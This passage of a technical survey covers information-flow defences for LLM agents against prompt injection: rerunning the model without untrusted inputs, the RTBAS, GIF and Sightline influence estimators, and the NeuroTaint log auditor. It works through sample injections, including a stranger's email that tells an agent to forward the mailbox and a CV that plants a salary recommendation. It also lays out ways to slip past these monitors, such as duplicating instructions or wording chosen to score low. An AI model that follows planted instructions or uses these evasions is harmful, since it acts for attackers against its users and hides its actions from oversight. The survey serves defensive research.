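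A system that relabelled the original call as trusted would put 11, the hour from the stranger's email, in the calendar. The second run leaves out that email, so nothing in the model's input would lead it to write 11.

The idea predates language models. In 2010, Devriese and Piessens proposed in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* that a system should run a program once for each security level. Each run gets the real inputs its level may see and dummy values for the rest, and only that run produces the outputs for that level. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld write in *Secure Multi-Execution* that this guarantees that public outputs do not depend on secret inputs, and that it leaves the behaviour of an already secure program unchanged. According to *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), no method can detect exactly which programs leak, so to avoid false alarms a system has to change how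 the program runs, and every known way of doing so uses multiple runs.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still calls propagating labels through language models an open problem, because an output's label can currently only be the union of its inputs' labels. Running the model again without the untrusted inputs applies the same coarse rule to a smaller input, so it does not solve that problem.

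The guarantee also depends on the smaller input being as trustworthy as its label indicates. In an agent, this could fail in two ways that the paper doesn't mention. If the model wrote a search query after reading an untrusted page, that page may have influenced which trusted documents came back. And if a search tool returns only the top ten results, an attacker who fills nine places can push trusted pages out without contributing any text to the final answer. Giving a tool's result the label of the call that produced it, as Costa and colleagues do, deals with the first problem but not the second.

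### The three emails

In the three-email task, only the stranger's Email 3 is untrusted, so the only smaller context to try is the one without it.

| What the model first writes | Likely without Email 3? | Label of the returned text | Trusted-action policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar entry that Email 2 asked for | Yes | T | Passes |
| A calendar entry that Email 3 asked for | No | U | Fails |
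| A summary of all three emails | No | U | Fails |
| A call that forwards the mailbox, as Email 3 instructed | No | U | Fails |

The calendar entry becomes trusted again if a colleague asked for the meeting, which was impossible with the single running label. The summary stays untrusted because it has to include something from the third email. With a very loose tolerance, the system might instead summarize only two emails and correctly label the result trusted, but the user asked for a summary of all three.

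The second run also has to leave out any reply that the model wrote after reading Email 3. If the agent has already drafted the summary, the model will not see that draft in the second run and may start on the summary again instead of creating the calendar entry. Costa and colleagues note that their framework can accommodate this relabelling, but they left it out for simplicity, so their AgentDojo results don't show how it would work inside a loop.

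### What the untrusted text can still decide

Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can add distracting text that prevents the label from improving, which makes the agent less useful. In the email task, the stranger could write that all meetings are cancelled. If the model then does not create the entry that Email 2 asked for, its answer no longer matches what it would produce from the trusted emails alone, and the label stays untrusted.

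There is a more general difficulty, which is an inference from the design and not an argument in their paper. The search reads the untrusted documents, and its result decides what the system returns. As a program, the method looks roughly like this:

```
if similar(y, trusted_part):
    return regenerate(trusted_part)    # label T
else:
    return y                           # label U
```

The condition depends on untrusted text, so information flows implicitly from that text to the choice of answer. CaMeL's stricter mode would give everything inside this branch the condition's label, so the regenerated answer would be labelled untrusted again. Labelling it trusted therefore means accepting one bit of untrusted influence.

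With two labels, that bit is fairly harmless, because it lets an attacker withhold a trusted answer but not write one. If the stranger had sent nothing, the agent would have answered from the trusted emails anyway. Withholding can still do damage when a task takes several steps. If an agent has to cancel one booking and make another, an attacker might block the cancellation and let the new booking through, leaving the user with two. With more than two labels, the attacker may also influence which of several trusted sets of documents the answer comes from.

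The bit matters more when the labels protect secrets. Suppose an agent answers outsiders' questions from public and private documents, and sends an answer only if the search finds that the public documents were enough to produce it. An outsider who gets no reply can infer that the private documents would have changed the answer. By asking many questions, the outsider could learn a lot about the private documents without seeing them.

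Researchers found this kind of leak in ordinary programs well before language models. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) describes programs that store data in containers whose labels change to fit the contents. If a secret determines whether a label changes, a program can learn the secret by observing the label. The tutorial *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (2022) lists several remedies, such as forbidding label changes that depend on sensitive data, or protecting each label with the label itself. The first remedy, applied strictly to regeneration, would forbid the relabelling.

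A simpler remedy is to choose the label in advance. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that a system that already knows which label the output needs can skip the search and give the model only documents at or below that label. The calendar tool would then always write the entry from the trusted emails, and the stranger's "all meetings are off" would affect neither the entry nor its label, as in secure multi-execution. The drawback is that the system no longer checks whether the trusted documents were enough to answer the question.

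The search is therefore most useful when nobody knows yet how the output will be used. Siddiqui and colleagues give as examples stored answers that a system may reuse for other people, and emails that recipients forward to others.

They also describe a form of endorsement that needs no extra mechanism. If an untrusted web page suggests a command and a university's IT administrator later confirms it in a trusted message, the model can produce the command from the trusted message alone, and the command gets a more trusted label. But the same process could endorse untrusted text by accident. If labels follow the sender, and a colleague replies to a stranger with the stranger's text quoted below, the quoted text arrives with a trusted label. The second run would then include any instruction hidden in it. The mistake is in the labels rather than the method, but it is easy to make with email.

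### How the number of calls grows

With two labels, the system needs one extra pass to score the answer and at most one extra run to regenerate it. With k labels in a strict order of trust, the search needs at most k − 1 scoring passes and stops at the first failure. The number of passes depends on the number of distinct labels, not the number of documents, so a hundred emails with two labels need no more passes than three emails do.

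Labels that name individual sources can take many more model calls to compute. If each of 14 documents has its own label and none ranks above another, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations. Siddiqui and colleagues state that the number of calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents in the worst case, though they expect typical searches to visit only a small part of the lattice. This worst case applies to finding every minimal label. If the score is monotone, a system that needs only one minimal label could find it in 14 calls by dropping the documents one at a time and putting back any whose removal makes the answer too unlikely. This shortcut is not in their paper, and the result could depend on the order in which the system tries the documents.

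They also suggest ways to reduce the computation each call needs. If the retrieved documents come last in the prompt, sorted from most to least trusted, each smaller context is the beginning of the full prompt, so a server can reuse the work it has already done on that part. The system can also stop scoring an answer once its likelihood has fallen too far.

A k-nearest-neighbours language model avoids repeated calls by keeping the documents out of the prompt. For each new token, the program finds the places in the documents where the model's internal state was most similar to its current one, and mixes the tokens that followed there into the model's own prediction. Checking a smaller set of documents needs only one extra call to the model, however many labels there are. However, this kind of model was much less accurate in the tests that follow.

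### The three datasets

No suitable test data existed, so Siddiqui and colleagues built three datasets. Each contains labelled documents, questions about the documents, and the labels a perfect search would find.

The first dataset is synthetic. It has 128 documents containing made-up identity numbers and dates of birth, each with its own label, and 64 questions that need facts from particular combinations of documents. Each question comes with 14 documents, including all the relevant ones. The search found exactly the right set of minimal labels for 85.94 percent of the questions with both the 7-billion- and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. The nearest-neighbours model did so for 53.12 and 57.81 percent, respectively.

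The 85.94 percent includes a correction that removes documents with a low average contribution to the score. Without the correction, the figure was about 81 percent. The result was also very sensitive to λ, and the best value for the synthetic data was too low for the news articles in the second dataset. A deployer would presumably have to tune λ again for each kind of task.

The second dataset pairs 240 trusted news articles with 240 less trusted ones on the same topics, all from an existing collection of real and fake news. GPT-4 wrote 3,465 questions about them. For 647 of these, the trusted article is enough, so a perfect search would improve the label. With the 7B model and a retriever that always found the relevant articles, the search improved 56.72 percent of these labels. A more realistic retriever lowered this to 49.77 percent. With the 70B model and the first retriever, the search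 improved 39.26 percent.

The overall gain is modest. The join was needlessly strict for fewer than one question in five, and the search corrected the label for about one in ten.

In 22.73 percent of cases, the 7B model had a "missed label", where the search chose the trusted label although the correct answer needed the untrusted article. The system would then write a new answer without that article. The trusted label would be correct for the new answer, so security would not be breached, but the answer might be incomplete or wrong.

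Siddiqui and colleagues define the percentage as a share of the cases in which the system improves a label, but the published figures for the news questions do not fit that definition. If 367 improvements were right and 22.73 percent of all improvements were wrong, about 108 were wrong, and the search would have found the correct label for about 89 percent of all questions. The reported figure is 74.69 percent, which implies nearly 600 wrong improvements if both figures cover the whole dataset. That is about 21 percent of the questions that needed the untrusted article, so the published percentage may be closer to a share of those questions. If so, more of the search's improvements were wrong than right.

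The third dataset most closely resembles agent use. It has 40 hand-written conversations in which a model calls a web, email or calendar search. The trusted result is enough to answer 20 of them, and the other 20 need the untrusted one. In the main test, the label search scored the model's own answers instead of the reference answers used for the first two datasets. With the 7B model, it improved 17 of the 20 labels that could be improved, and the missed-label rate of 5.56 percent matches 1 wrong improvement out of 18. With the 70B model, it improved 19, and the rate matches 2 wrong out of 21.

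The paper's headline claim of an improvement in more than 85 percent of cases comes from these results. But a result of 17 out of 20 conversations is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 64 to 95 percent.

When Siddiqui and colleagues scored the reference answers on this dataset instead, every label was right. Almost all the errors had come from questions the model failed to answer properly even with the full context, so the search was for the source of a bad answer.

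They also checked whether the second run changed what the user would read, by measuring how much its text overlapped with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out the untrusted documents changed the overlap by less than 0.03 where the trusted ones were enough, and lowered it by more than 0.3 where the trusted ones were not.

### Asking the model which inputs it used

Asking the model which documents were influential takes less compute than searching for them. Siddiqui and colleagues compared this with their search on two of the datasets. The figures are percentages.

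| Test | Llama-2 model | Search | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic set, exact match | 7B | 85.94 | 1.59 |
| Synthetic set, exact match | 70B | 85.94 | 12.70 |
| Agent conversations, labels improved | 7B | 85.0 | 45.0 |
| Agent conversations, labels improved | 70B | 95.0 | 80.0 |
| Agent conversations, missed labels | 7B | 5.56 | 0.0 |
| Agent conversations, missed labels | 70B | 9.53 | 11.11 |

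On the synthetic set, the 7B model named the right documents for 1 of 63 questions. The task was much easier with two labels, and the 70B model came fairly close to matching the search. Siddiqui and colleagues regard these results as a lower bound, because a better prompt might have helped.

All these figures are now dated because they come from Llama-2 models, released in 2023, even though the paper appeared in a journal in 2025 and Siddiqui and colleagues last revised it in January 2026. No one seems to have published a replication of the full method with current models.

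*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest newer test, which does not run the model again. It uses prompts from open-source programs to test methods for deciding which inputs a model's answer had used. When asked, Qwen3-8B, an open model, said the answer had used the input in at least 98.5 percent of cases, although 12 to 14 percent of the inputs had not contributed. Asking a small model this way would leave almost every label unchanged. Measuring how much less likely the answer became without an input, which resembles the search, worked considerably better.

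Larger models may be much better at this. To decide which inputs had contributed, Xu and colleagues took the majority view of three far stronger models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1. The three agreed substantially even before they saw each other's judgements. However, they were judging finished exchanges rather than reporting on their own answers. Each judgement took about 13 seconds and cost about 4 US cents, which would be slow and expensive for an agent that had to check every input to every call.

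A system could also combine the two approaches by asking a strong model which documents mattered and then running the original model on only those with an acceptable label. An untrusted email could mislead the strong model, for instance with a claim that the answer never relied on the email. The second run would still leave the email out, so the answer might be worse but would not be generated from the email's text.

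## Estimating how much each input shaped the output

Running the model again requires extra calls, and the second answer may lack something the user needed. A system could instead keep the first answer, estimate how much each input shaped it, and join only the labels of the inputs that score above a threshold. But if the estimate overlooks a stranger's email, the system puts a trusted label on text that the stranger influenced.

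### RTBAS and its two screeners

RTBAS (Robust Tool-Based Agent System; Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates influence but does not keep the original output. Each step of the agent runs as follows.

1. A screener decides which regions of the context matter for the next action. A region is any stretch of text with its own label, such as one field of a tool's result.
2. Ordinary code joins the labels of those regions.
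3. The code blanks out every region whose label does not lie at or below that join, and the model writes its tool call from the rest.
4. If the join violates the policy for the tool, the user has to confirm the call.

The first kind of screener is another language model. It receives the whole context with numbered markers around each region and lists the regions the next step needs.

The other screener uses attention. The agent drafts its next message, and a small open model processes the context and the draft together. For each input token, the program multiplies the attention the token received by the gradient of the loss, which approximates how much less likely the draft would become if the model ignored that token. A small neural network turns these scores into a yes or no for each region.

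The raw scores overlap too much for a simple cut-off. Zhong and colleagues scored 3,424 pairs, each made up of an input and a tool call. Between 74 and 86 percent of the scores for unrelated pairs were below 0.2, but so were 14 percent of the scores for related pairs in GPT-4o's transcripts and 44 percent in Claude's. The trained network did better but was still wrong on about one in five held-out cases.

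Those errors do not let an attack through, because the model never sees the blanked text when it writes the call. The second run in Siddiqui and colleagues' method provides the same safeguard. If the screener wrongly leaves out the stranger's email, the agent works without it and may fail the task. If it wrongly selects the email, the user gets a needless request for confirmation. With only two labels, selecting one untrusted region also unblanks all the others, since they have the same label.

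On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy. In one workspace task, the planted instruction was inside text labelled as the user's own, which RTBAS did not track. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10 percent with the model as screener and by 7.4 percent with attention. In Slack, only 22 percent and 33 percent of tasks succeeded, respectively, because many of them involve reading an untrusted website and acting on it. No user was present to confirm blocked calls, so these figures show what the agent can do alone. The attention network's training data also came from AgentDojo, which probably inflates its results.

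Zhong and colleagues also wrote 37 tasks involving private data, such as booking a flight with a stored credit card. Asking the user about every call produced needless requests in 11 of them. The model screener cut this to 3 tasks and the attention screener to 6. Both screeners failed to ask in 4 tasks where the agent needed the private data, but RTBAS had blanked that data, so no secret leaked. The screeners roughly doubled the time and cost of a banking task.

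### GIF: from small changes to bits

In *GIF* (Geometric Information Flow), Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) measure how much each input influenced an answer the model has already written. In their example, a hiring agent must advance only candidates with five years of relevant experience. An applicant with two years hides an instruction in his CV to recommend him at a salary of $200,000, and the agent complies. GIF estimates that 82 bits flowed into the recommendation from the planted instruction, 27 from the hiring criteria and 16 from the rest of the context.

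The calculation uses the fact that a language model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers.

1. Choose a span of the input, such as the stranger's email, and one position in the output.
2. Imagine adding a little random noise U, with variance τ, to the embeddings of the span. The model then gives slightly different probabilities to the next token, Y.
3. The quantity of interest is the mutual information I(U; Y), which measures how much the token reveals about the noise. It is zero if the noise makes no difference to the output.
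4. An exact calculation would have to average the model's output over every possible value of the noise, which is impractical. GIF therefore replaces the model with a linear approximation around the actual prompt.

The approximation combines three matrices. J holds the rate at which the model's final internal state changes with each number in the span, W converts that state into a raw score for each possible token, and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ describes how changes in the scores move the probabilities p. Together they give

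M = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J

For a small change u in the span, the distance between the old and new probabilities (their Kullback–Leibler divergence) is about ½ uᵀMu. A much simpler system, which multiplies U by a fixed matrix and adds standard Gaussian noise, reproduces exactly these distances if the matrix is chosen to match M. Information theory has a formula for how much such a noisy channel transmits, and GIF uses the result as its measure:

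GIF(τ) = ½ log det(I + τM) ≤ (τ/2) tr M

The trace on the right, tr M, is the sum of M's diagonal entries. It is a substitute that takes less computation, because a program can estimate it from a few random probes without building M.

Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, and a single input number moves the score of one of them at rate g. Then M = g²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the more likely token. With g = 2 and τ = 0.1, GIF gives about 0.069 bits when p = 0.5 but only 0.003 bits when p = 0.99. The input affects the score equally in both cases, but a small change in the score barely changes the probabilities when one token is already very likely.

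### What "locally sound" covers

Štorek and colleagues prove that GIF is locally sound, meaning that as the noise variance τ shrinks towards zero,

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF(τ) + o(τ)

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. For tiny enough changes, the measure therefore does not understate the flow by any amount that matters. They checked the proof in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematics step by step, and they note that this certifies the theorem and not any deployed model.

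An attacker does not make tiny changes, though. Applying a policy requires knowing whether the agent would have acted differently if the stranger had written something else or nothing at all, which is a large change. The theorem doesn't give the error for a change of any particular size, because that depends on how sharply the model curves around the prompt, which nobody has measured for a real model.

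The implementation also loosens the guarantee because it estimates the trace from random probes. The standard bound for that method requires 38 probes to get within 50 percent of the true value with 95 percent probability. In a test on 150 output tokens, a setting as low as 1 ranked the input tokens almost as an exact calculation did (a rank correlation of 0.957), but the scores themselves were far off. Štorek and colleagues conclude that low settings are enough when the system needs only a ranking.

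They use only the ranking. Their tests look at the top k input tokens instead of comparing a number of bits with a limit, because scores from different methods are not on a common scale. The theorem bounds an amount, so it has little bearing on a decision that depends on rank.

### What the GIF experiments found

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on AgentDojo, on MSB (another benchmark of prompt injection against agents with tools), and on AgentDAM, which tests whether browsing agents leak private data. They used six open models with between 8 and 120 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the program had access to the positions of the planted instruction or the private data in the input. It measured what share of GIF's top-ranked tokens came from this text, and whether that share was higher in runs where the agent had violated the policy.

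This isolates the quality of the ranking, but the task is easier than it would be in a deployed agent. A deployed system can only label a whole email as untrusted, and a legitimate email may rank high because the user asked for a summary of it.

Using the top 50 tokens, GIF ranked a random violating run above a random clean one 91 percent of the time on AgentDojo, 92 percent on MSB and 75 percent on AgentDAM. Guessing would score 50 percent. A simpler method, which ranks tokens by how strongly they affect the one token the model produced, reached 90, 92 and 74 percent. GIF's extra geometry therefore added little on these tests, though it helped somewhat more when the system used only the top five tokens.

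In the second experiment, which was closer to real use, GIF picked the one to three input spans that most influenced a tool call, and a language model read them with the user's task and decided whether to allow the call. Depending on the model and the measure, it scored 0.97 to 1.22 times as high as it did with the whole transcript. On AgentDojo and MSB, showing only one span instead of the whole transcript used 63 to 73 percent fewer tokens. Small models gained most, since they no longer had to find the decisive sentence among thousands of harmless ones.

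GIF also found influence that the benchmark's scoring missed. In one task, a planted message told the agent to send the contents of a particular email to an outside address. The agent sent something else to that address, so the benchmark recorded a failed attack. But GIF traced 31 percent of the flow into the recipient's address to the planted text, which is information that a policy checking only the recipient would need.

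GIF needs access to a model's internals, which companies rarely provide. Štorek and colleagues therefore used a model with 0.6 billion parameters to compute the scores for transcripts written by a model with 120 billion. The final accuracy (an F1 score) changed by at most 0.7 points.

### Sightline and its calibrated misses

Xu and colleagues, who built Sightline, object to GIF because of a problem that the toy case above also shows. Sensitivity to small changes vanishes when the model is confident, even if the input decided the answer. Xu and colleagues construct a model that picks one token if an input number is 1 and another if it is −1. When the input is 1, GIF's trace is less than a millionth, yet flipping the sign changes the output. Such confidence is common in real models, and for one in five of its outputs, Qwen3-8B gave all other tokens combined less than 1 percent of the probability.

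Sightline uses attention instead. In a transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information between positions in the text. Xu and colleagues prove that small changes to an input cannot affect the output if no later position attends to that input. But a model can attend to text that it then doesn't use, so heavy attention alone doesn't show influence. Xu and colleagues also prove that faint attention cannot rule out influence.

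Sightline learns from examples how to estimate each input's influence on the output. It runs the model once over the finished prompt and output and records how strongly the output attended to each input in each of the model's attention heads, the units that compute attention separately from one another. For Qwen3-8B, this gives 3,456 numbers per input. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, combines them into one score.

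The examples are prompts in open-source programs, with slots for values such as a user's question or a retrieved document. The classifier was trained on 8,105 slot-output pairs. Xu and colleagues then collected about 4,900 new pairs for each of four models, from 2,103 families of repositories. They could not record the values real users had supplied, so a language model proposed plausible ones from the surrounding code. Three strong models judged these cases, counting an input as used if the output visibly reflected its content or the content determined a decision.

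Calibration sets the threshold below which Sightline treats an input as unused. It draws one input that was really used from each repository family and sorts their scores. For a tolerated miss rate α and n families, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

With 1,000 families and α = 1 percent, k is 10. If a new family is drawn in the same way as the others, its score is equally likely to land anywhere in the order, so the probability that it falls below the tenth lowest of the 1,000 is at most 10 in 1,001. This bound holds for any score, but a bad score makes the threshold so low that almost nothing falls below it.

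At this setting, Sightline missed about 1 percent of the used inputs and cleared 43.9 to 65.6 percent of the unused ones, depending on the model. The best competing method on each model cleared 22.4 to 37.7 percent. When the threshold came from the older collection, Sightline cleared 43.8 to 60.1 percent.

The gain over the join is smaller than these figures suggest, because few of the inputs in this data were unused. Clearing about half of the unused inputs removes between 5 and 9 percent of all labels. An agent with fifty emails in its context has many more irrelevant inputs, and Xu and colleagues report that Sightline also removed about half of the unnecessary labels in an agent. In that test, no attack got past a policy that blocks consequential actions with untrusted labels.

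The 1 percent miss rate is also an average. In a separate analysis, with the threshold set to miss 5 percent of used inputs overall, Sightline missed 10.1 percent and GIF missed 27.4 percent among the outputs the model was most confident about. A deployer can make the miss rates more even by calibrating the threshold separately for each level of confidence.

### Two tests with opposite results

Both teams compared their method with the attention screener from RTBAS, and Xu and colleagues also tested GIF. All figures are percentages. Macro-F1 averages the accuracy on used and unused inputs. Marking every input as used would score about 47.

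| Test | GIF | RTBAS attention screener | Sightline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking violating runs above clean ones, AgentDojo | 91 | 84 | Not tested |
| The same, MSB | 92 | 76 | Not tested |
| The same, AgentDAM | 75 | 57 | Not tested |
| Telling used from unused inputs, Qwen3-8B (Macro-F1) | 59.6 | 72.9 | 86.0 |
| Unused inputs cleared at about 1 percent misses, Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 29.4 | 65.6 |

GIF does better than the RTBAS screener in the first three rows, which come from Štorek and colleagues, and worse in the last two, which come from Xu and colleagues. Each team's own method did best on the test that team designed.

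The tests also measure different things. Those in the first three rows check whether a successful attack leaves planted text near the top of a ranking. Those in the last two check whether a score can show that an input had no effect, which a system needs to know before it drops an untrusted label. GIF appears better suited to finding suspicious influence than to ruling it out. Each team also had to rebuild the competing methods, and details such as the training data for the RTBAS network differ.

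### Amounts instead of yes or no

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes three ways to avoid label creep. The first is graded labels, which record how much information an output carries about each labelled input, rather than a yes or no. The second is to remove or alter inputs and measure how the distribution of the agent's actions changes. The third is to derive from the model's internals a simpler algorithm that ordinary information-flow rules could be applied to.

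FIDES already limits how much an input can shape the output by restricting the format of its typed answers, and that limit holds whatever the attacker writes. A graded label would instead record a measured amount of influence, so it would be only as reliable as the measurement.

Amounts would also need a rule for adding them up across calls. If a policy ignores any flow under 0.5 bits, twenty calls at 0.4 bits each can carry up to 8 bits from the same stranger, enough to choose among 256 options, without any call exceeding the limit. Misses also accumulate, because Sightline's error rate applies to one model call and an agent feeds each output into the next. If each of ten successive calls has an independent 1 percent chance of losing the label, the label is lost about 10 percent of the time.

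A labelling system must also set the span of text that each label covers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that tokens give no natural boundary, and it suggests using existing ones such as messages, the role of a message's author, or the website a text came from. RTBAS labels fields, so an email's sender can be trusted while its subject and body are not. Sightline uses the slots in a program's prompt, and GIF can score single tokens.

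Setting the limit per token or per email can change which input is flagged. GIF's trace for a span is the sum of the traces for its tokens. In a made-up example, one email has 400 tokens that each score 0.01, and another contains a five-token instruction whose tokens each score 0.5. A limit of 0.1 per token flags only the instruction, while a limit of 3 per email flags only the long email, because its total is 4 and the instruction's is 2.5.

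Averaging over a whole call's output can also hide the one token that matters, as perplexity did with the hour of the meeting.

### The three emails with invented scores

Suppose a system handles the calendar entry in the three-email task under the trusted-action policy. It keeps the agent's original call and drops the untrusted label of Email 3, which came from a stranger, if that email's influence on the call scores below a threshold. The scores below are made up for illustration.

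| How the entry came about | Score of Email 3 (invented) | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email 2 asked for it, and Email 3 is about parking | 0.4 | Blocked | Runs | Runs |
| Email 3 asked for it openly | 6.0 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Email 2 asked for it, and Email 3 changed the hour | 0.7 | Blocked | Blocked | Runs |
| Email 3 asked for it, in words that make the model almost certain | 0.2 | Blocked | Runs | Runs |

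At 0.1, the system blocks the harmless entry too, so it does no better than the join. At 0.5, it corrects the over-tainting in the first row but also runs the call in the last row, which the stranger caused. At 1.0, the stranger can change the hour as well.

No threshold gets all four right, because the last row scores lower than the first. A better estimator might separate them for ordinary email, but the stranger can keep rewriting Email 3 until its score is low, whereas Email 2's author has no reason to do so.

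RTBAS would handle the last row differently. If its screener wrongly marked Email 3 as irrelevant, the model would write its call without seeing the email and would have no reason to create the entry.

### When an attacker chooses the data

Sightline's 1 percent figure holds if new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning that they could just as well have been part of it. Xu and colleagues state this condition. They calibrated on plausible values for ordinary programs, and when they tested Sightline on a different collection, they moved from one set of open-source repositories to another. An attacker's email does not meet the condition, because the attacker writes it with the threshold in mind.

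*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that security systems do rely on probabilities, for instance in cryptography, but those probabilities rest on problems that are hard for an attacker to solve. A miss rate measured on non-adversarial data has no such backing. Even if the rate held under attack, a stranger who sent a hundred emails, each with an independent 1 percent chance of losing its label, would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through.

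The designs of these methods suggest a different attack on each, though these attacks are inferences and not reported results. An attacker could try to lower GIF's score by finding wording that makes the model very confident in the planted action. Against methods that remove one input at a time, the attacker could put the same instruction in two emails, so that removing either one changes nothing. Xu and colleagues measured this effect with harmless text. When they inserted two extra copies of a value, single-removal methods' scores for detecting its use fell from 92.9–96.6 to 54.0–68.8, close to guessing, while Sightline stayed above 99.

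Sightline may be vulnerable to a different attack. Its classifier gives some attention heads negative weights because their attention indicates text that the model ignores, so text that draws attention from those heads would lower its own score. An attacker could search for such text without access to the agent's model, because small open models can compute scores that work for much larger ones. This also helps defenders who use closed models.

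Zhong and colleagues argue that a wrong estimate cannot compromise security in RTBAS, because the code removes whatever the screener dismissed. This holds as long as the labels are right and the system writes the call again after the removal.

Štorek and colleagues argue that demanding zero influence is too strict for language models, since any token may weakly affect any later one, and that small checks on single prompts or tool calls miss influence that builds up. They present GIF combined with a language-model judge as a source of evidence, not a replacement for a formal policy, and leave a formal rule for permitting flows to future work. None of their experiments includes an attacker who tries to score low on GIF. The judge also has to read the attacker's highlighted text, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that a second model used as a guard is still vulnerable to inputs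 written to fool it.

Xu and colleagues prove that neither attention nor sensitivity can certify that an input had no influence, so any system that drops labels on this evidence will sometimes be wrong and should report how often. They examined 11,746 inputs that Qwen3-8B used, and each received at least 1 percent of the attention in 11 or more heads, so no ordinary input influenced the output while receiving almost no attention. Their proof still allows for someone writing an input that does.

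These estimates are safer for choosing which text to remove before the model writes a call, or which sentence to show a user who is about to approve one, than for removing the untrusted label from a call that already exists. A mistake in the first two uses makes the system somewhat less useful or wastes some of the user's attention, while a mistake in the last lets the call run.

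## NeuroTaint and the auditing of agent logs

Estimates of how much an input influenced an agent are too unreliable to approve a call before it runs, but the same kind of evidence can help someone work out afterwards why the agent acted as it did. A label on the context is little help with this. It shows that a stranger's email was in the context when the agent acted, which is true of nearly every action in a long session, but not whether the email affected the action.

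NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues released in April 2026, looks through an agent's log for paths from untrusted sources to consequential actions. It reports each path with the steps in between and a confidence score.

### Three ways to reach an action

The system's designers start from three cases that are hard to find by searching a log for copied text.

- **Paraphrase.** A web page tells an agent to send private data to an outsider. The model rewords the instruction before acting on it, so the outgoing email does not repeat the page's sentences.
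- **Redirected decision.** An email posing as company policy gets the agent to forward later mail to an outside address. The forwarded messages are ordinary and contain nothing from the "policy" email. This is an implicit flow.
- **Stored note.** The agent saves a summary of a planted page in one session. In a later session it retrieves the note and copies an outsider on its mail. The second session's log doesn't contain the page at all.

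### How the audit works

A developer lists which tools count as untrusted sources and which as consequential actions, then attaches a recorder to the agent. The recorder builds a graph with one node for each tool call, which stores the call's arguments, taint and session. Each edge has a taint label, the kind of evidence for that label and a confidence score.

The program saves the source's labels next to the stored note and writes the whole graph to disk. When a later session retrieves the note, the program reloads the labels and the graph, which links the note to the original page again. It doesn't report anything yet, because the agent may never use the note.

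The program starts its check at a consequential call. It uses the graph to find every untrusted source that could have reached the call, then compares the text of those sources with the call's arguments, applying the strictest test first.

That test looks for a random marker that the program adds to each source's output when the agent reads it. Finding the marker in an argument is strong evidence of copying. But the marker has to be added while the agent is running, so the test can't be applied to an old log. The designers expect an appended marker to survive most summaries, though a summary that cuts off the end of a long page would lose it.

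The program then measures shared wording:

overlap = |LCS(source, argument)| / min(|source|, |argument|)

LCS is the longest sequence the two texts share, and an overlap of 0.15 is enough to report a flow. If length is measured in characters, a 40-character argument needs only six matching characters, so sharing the word "meeting" would meet the threshold.

To detect reworded text, a small model turns the source and the argument into embeddings, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. The program reports a flow if their similarity reaches 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory. A long page with one planted sentence may not, as a whole, closely resemble the argument, so the program also compares each piece of the page with the argument.

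Only if all of these tests find nothing does the program try a counterfactual, which is meant for redirected decisions. Let Π′ be the run that would have happened if the source had returned something neutral. The source influenced the call if

call ∉ Π′ or arguments in Π′ ≠ arguments in the log

NeuroTaint replaces the source's text with a placeholder such as "No relevant information found" and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call with the same arguments. If the model answers no, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow. The model also generates the confidence score, which the designers warn is not a calibrated probability.

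When there are several sources, the program replaces them one at a time. This works when an action needed both of two sources, because replacing either one stops the action. It fails when either source alone was enough, as with the duplicated values that misled the single-removal methods Xu and colleagues tested.

### Predicting a second run and carrying one out

The definition describes a second run, but under NeuroTaint's published prompt, a model predicts that run instead. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, argues against relying on models to judge logs. On the Who&When benchmark, the best such judge found the step that caused a failure only about 14 percent of the time. Picking one step out of a long run is harder than answering yes or no about a single source, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to NeuroTaint. On NeuroTaint's own benchmark, the audit caught 37 of 40 redirected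 decisions.

Shah's alternative restores the agent's state at a chosen step, changes something there, such as a tool's result, and lets the agent continue. It repeats this several times because a model's choices vary from run to run. Suppose an agent creates a calendar entry in 18 of 20 runs with a stranger's email and in 3 of 20 without it. The email clearly made a difference, but a single run without it had a 15 percent chance of producing the entry anyway.

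Repeated runs can also divide responsibility between causes. If a failure needs two bad steps, undoing either one prevents it, so each step looks fully responsible. Shah instead averages each step's effect over the combinations of other steps that could be held fixed, a method known as the Shapley value. In a synthetic test with two equal planted causes, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those causes and almost nothing to a third step.

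Auditing by replay is difficult for consequential actions because nobody wants to repeat them. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and leave out real ones with side effects. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a similar method for repairing failed runs, which re-executes the changed steps when something like a Python interpreter can do it and otherwise relies on prediction. An auditor checking a payment or an email therefore needs a simulated tool or has to accept a prediction.

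### TaintBench and its breakdown

To test NeuroTaint, its designers built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 open-source frameworks for building agents. The source's content should reach or influence a consequential action in half of the scenarios and should not in the rest. Two of the designers reviewed every scenario template before computing any scores. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, and a scenario counted as flagged only if a detector flagged it in at least three of five runs.

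The headline measure is F1, which combines correct flags (TP), false alarms (FP) and misses (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

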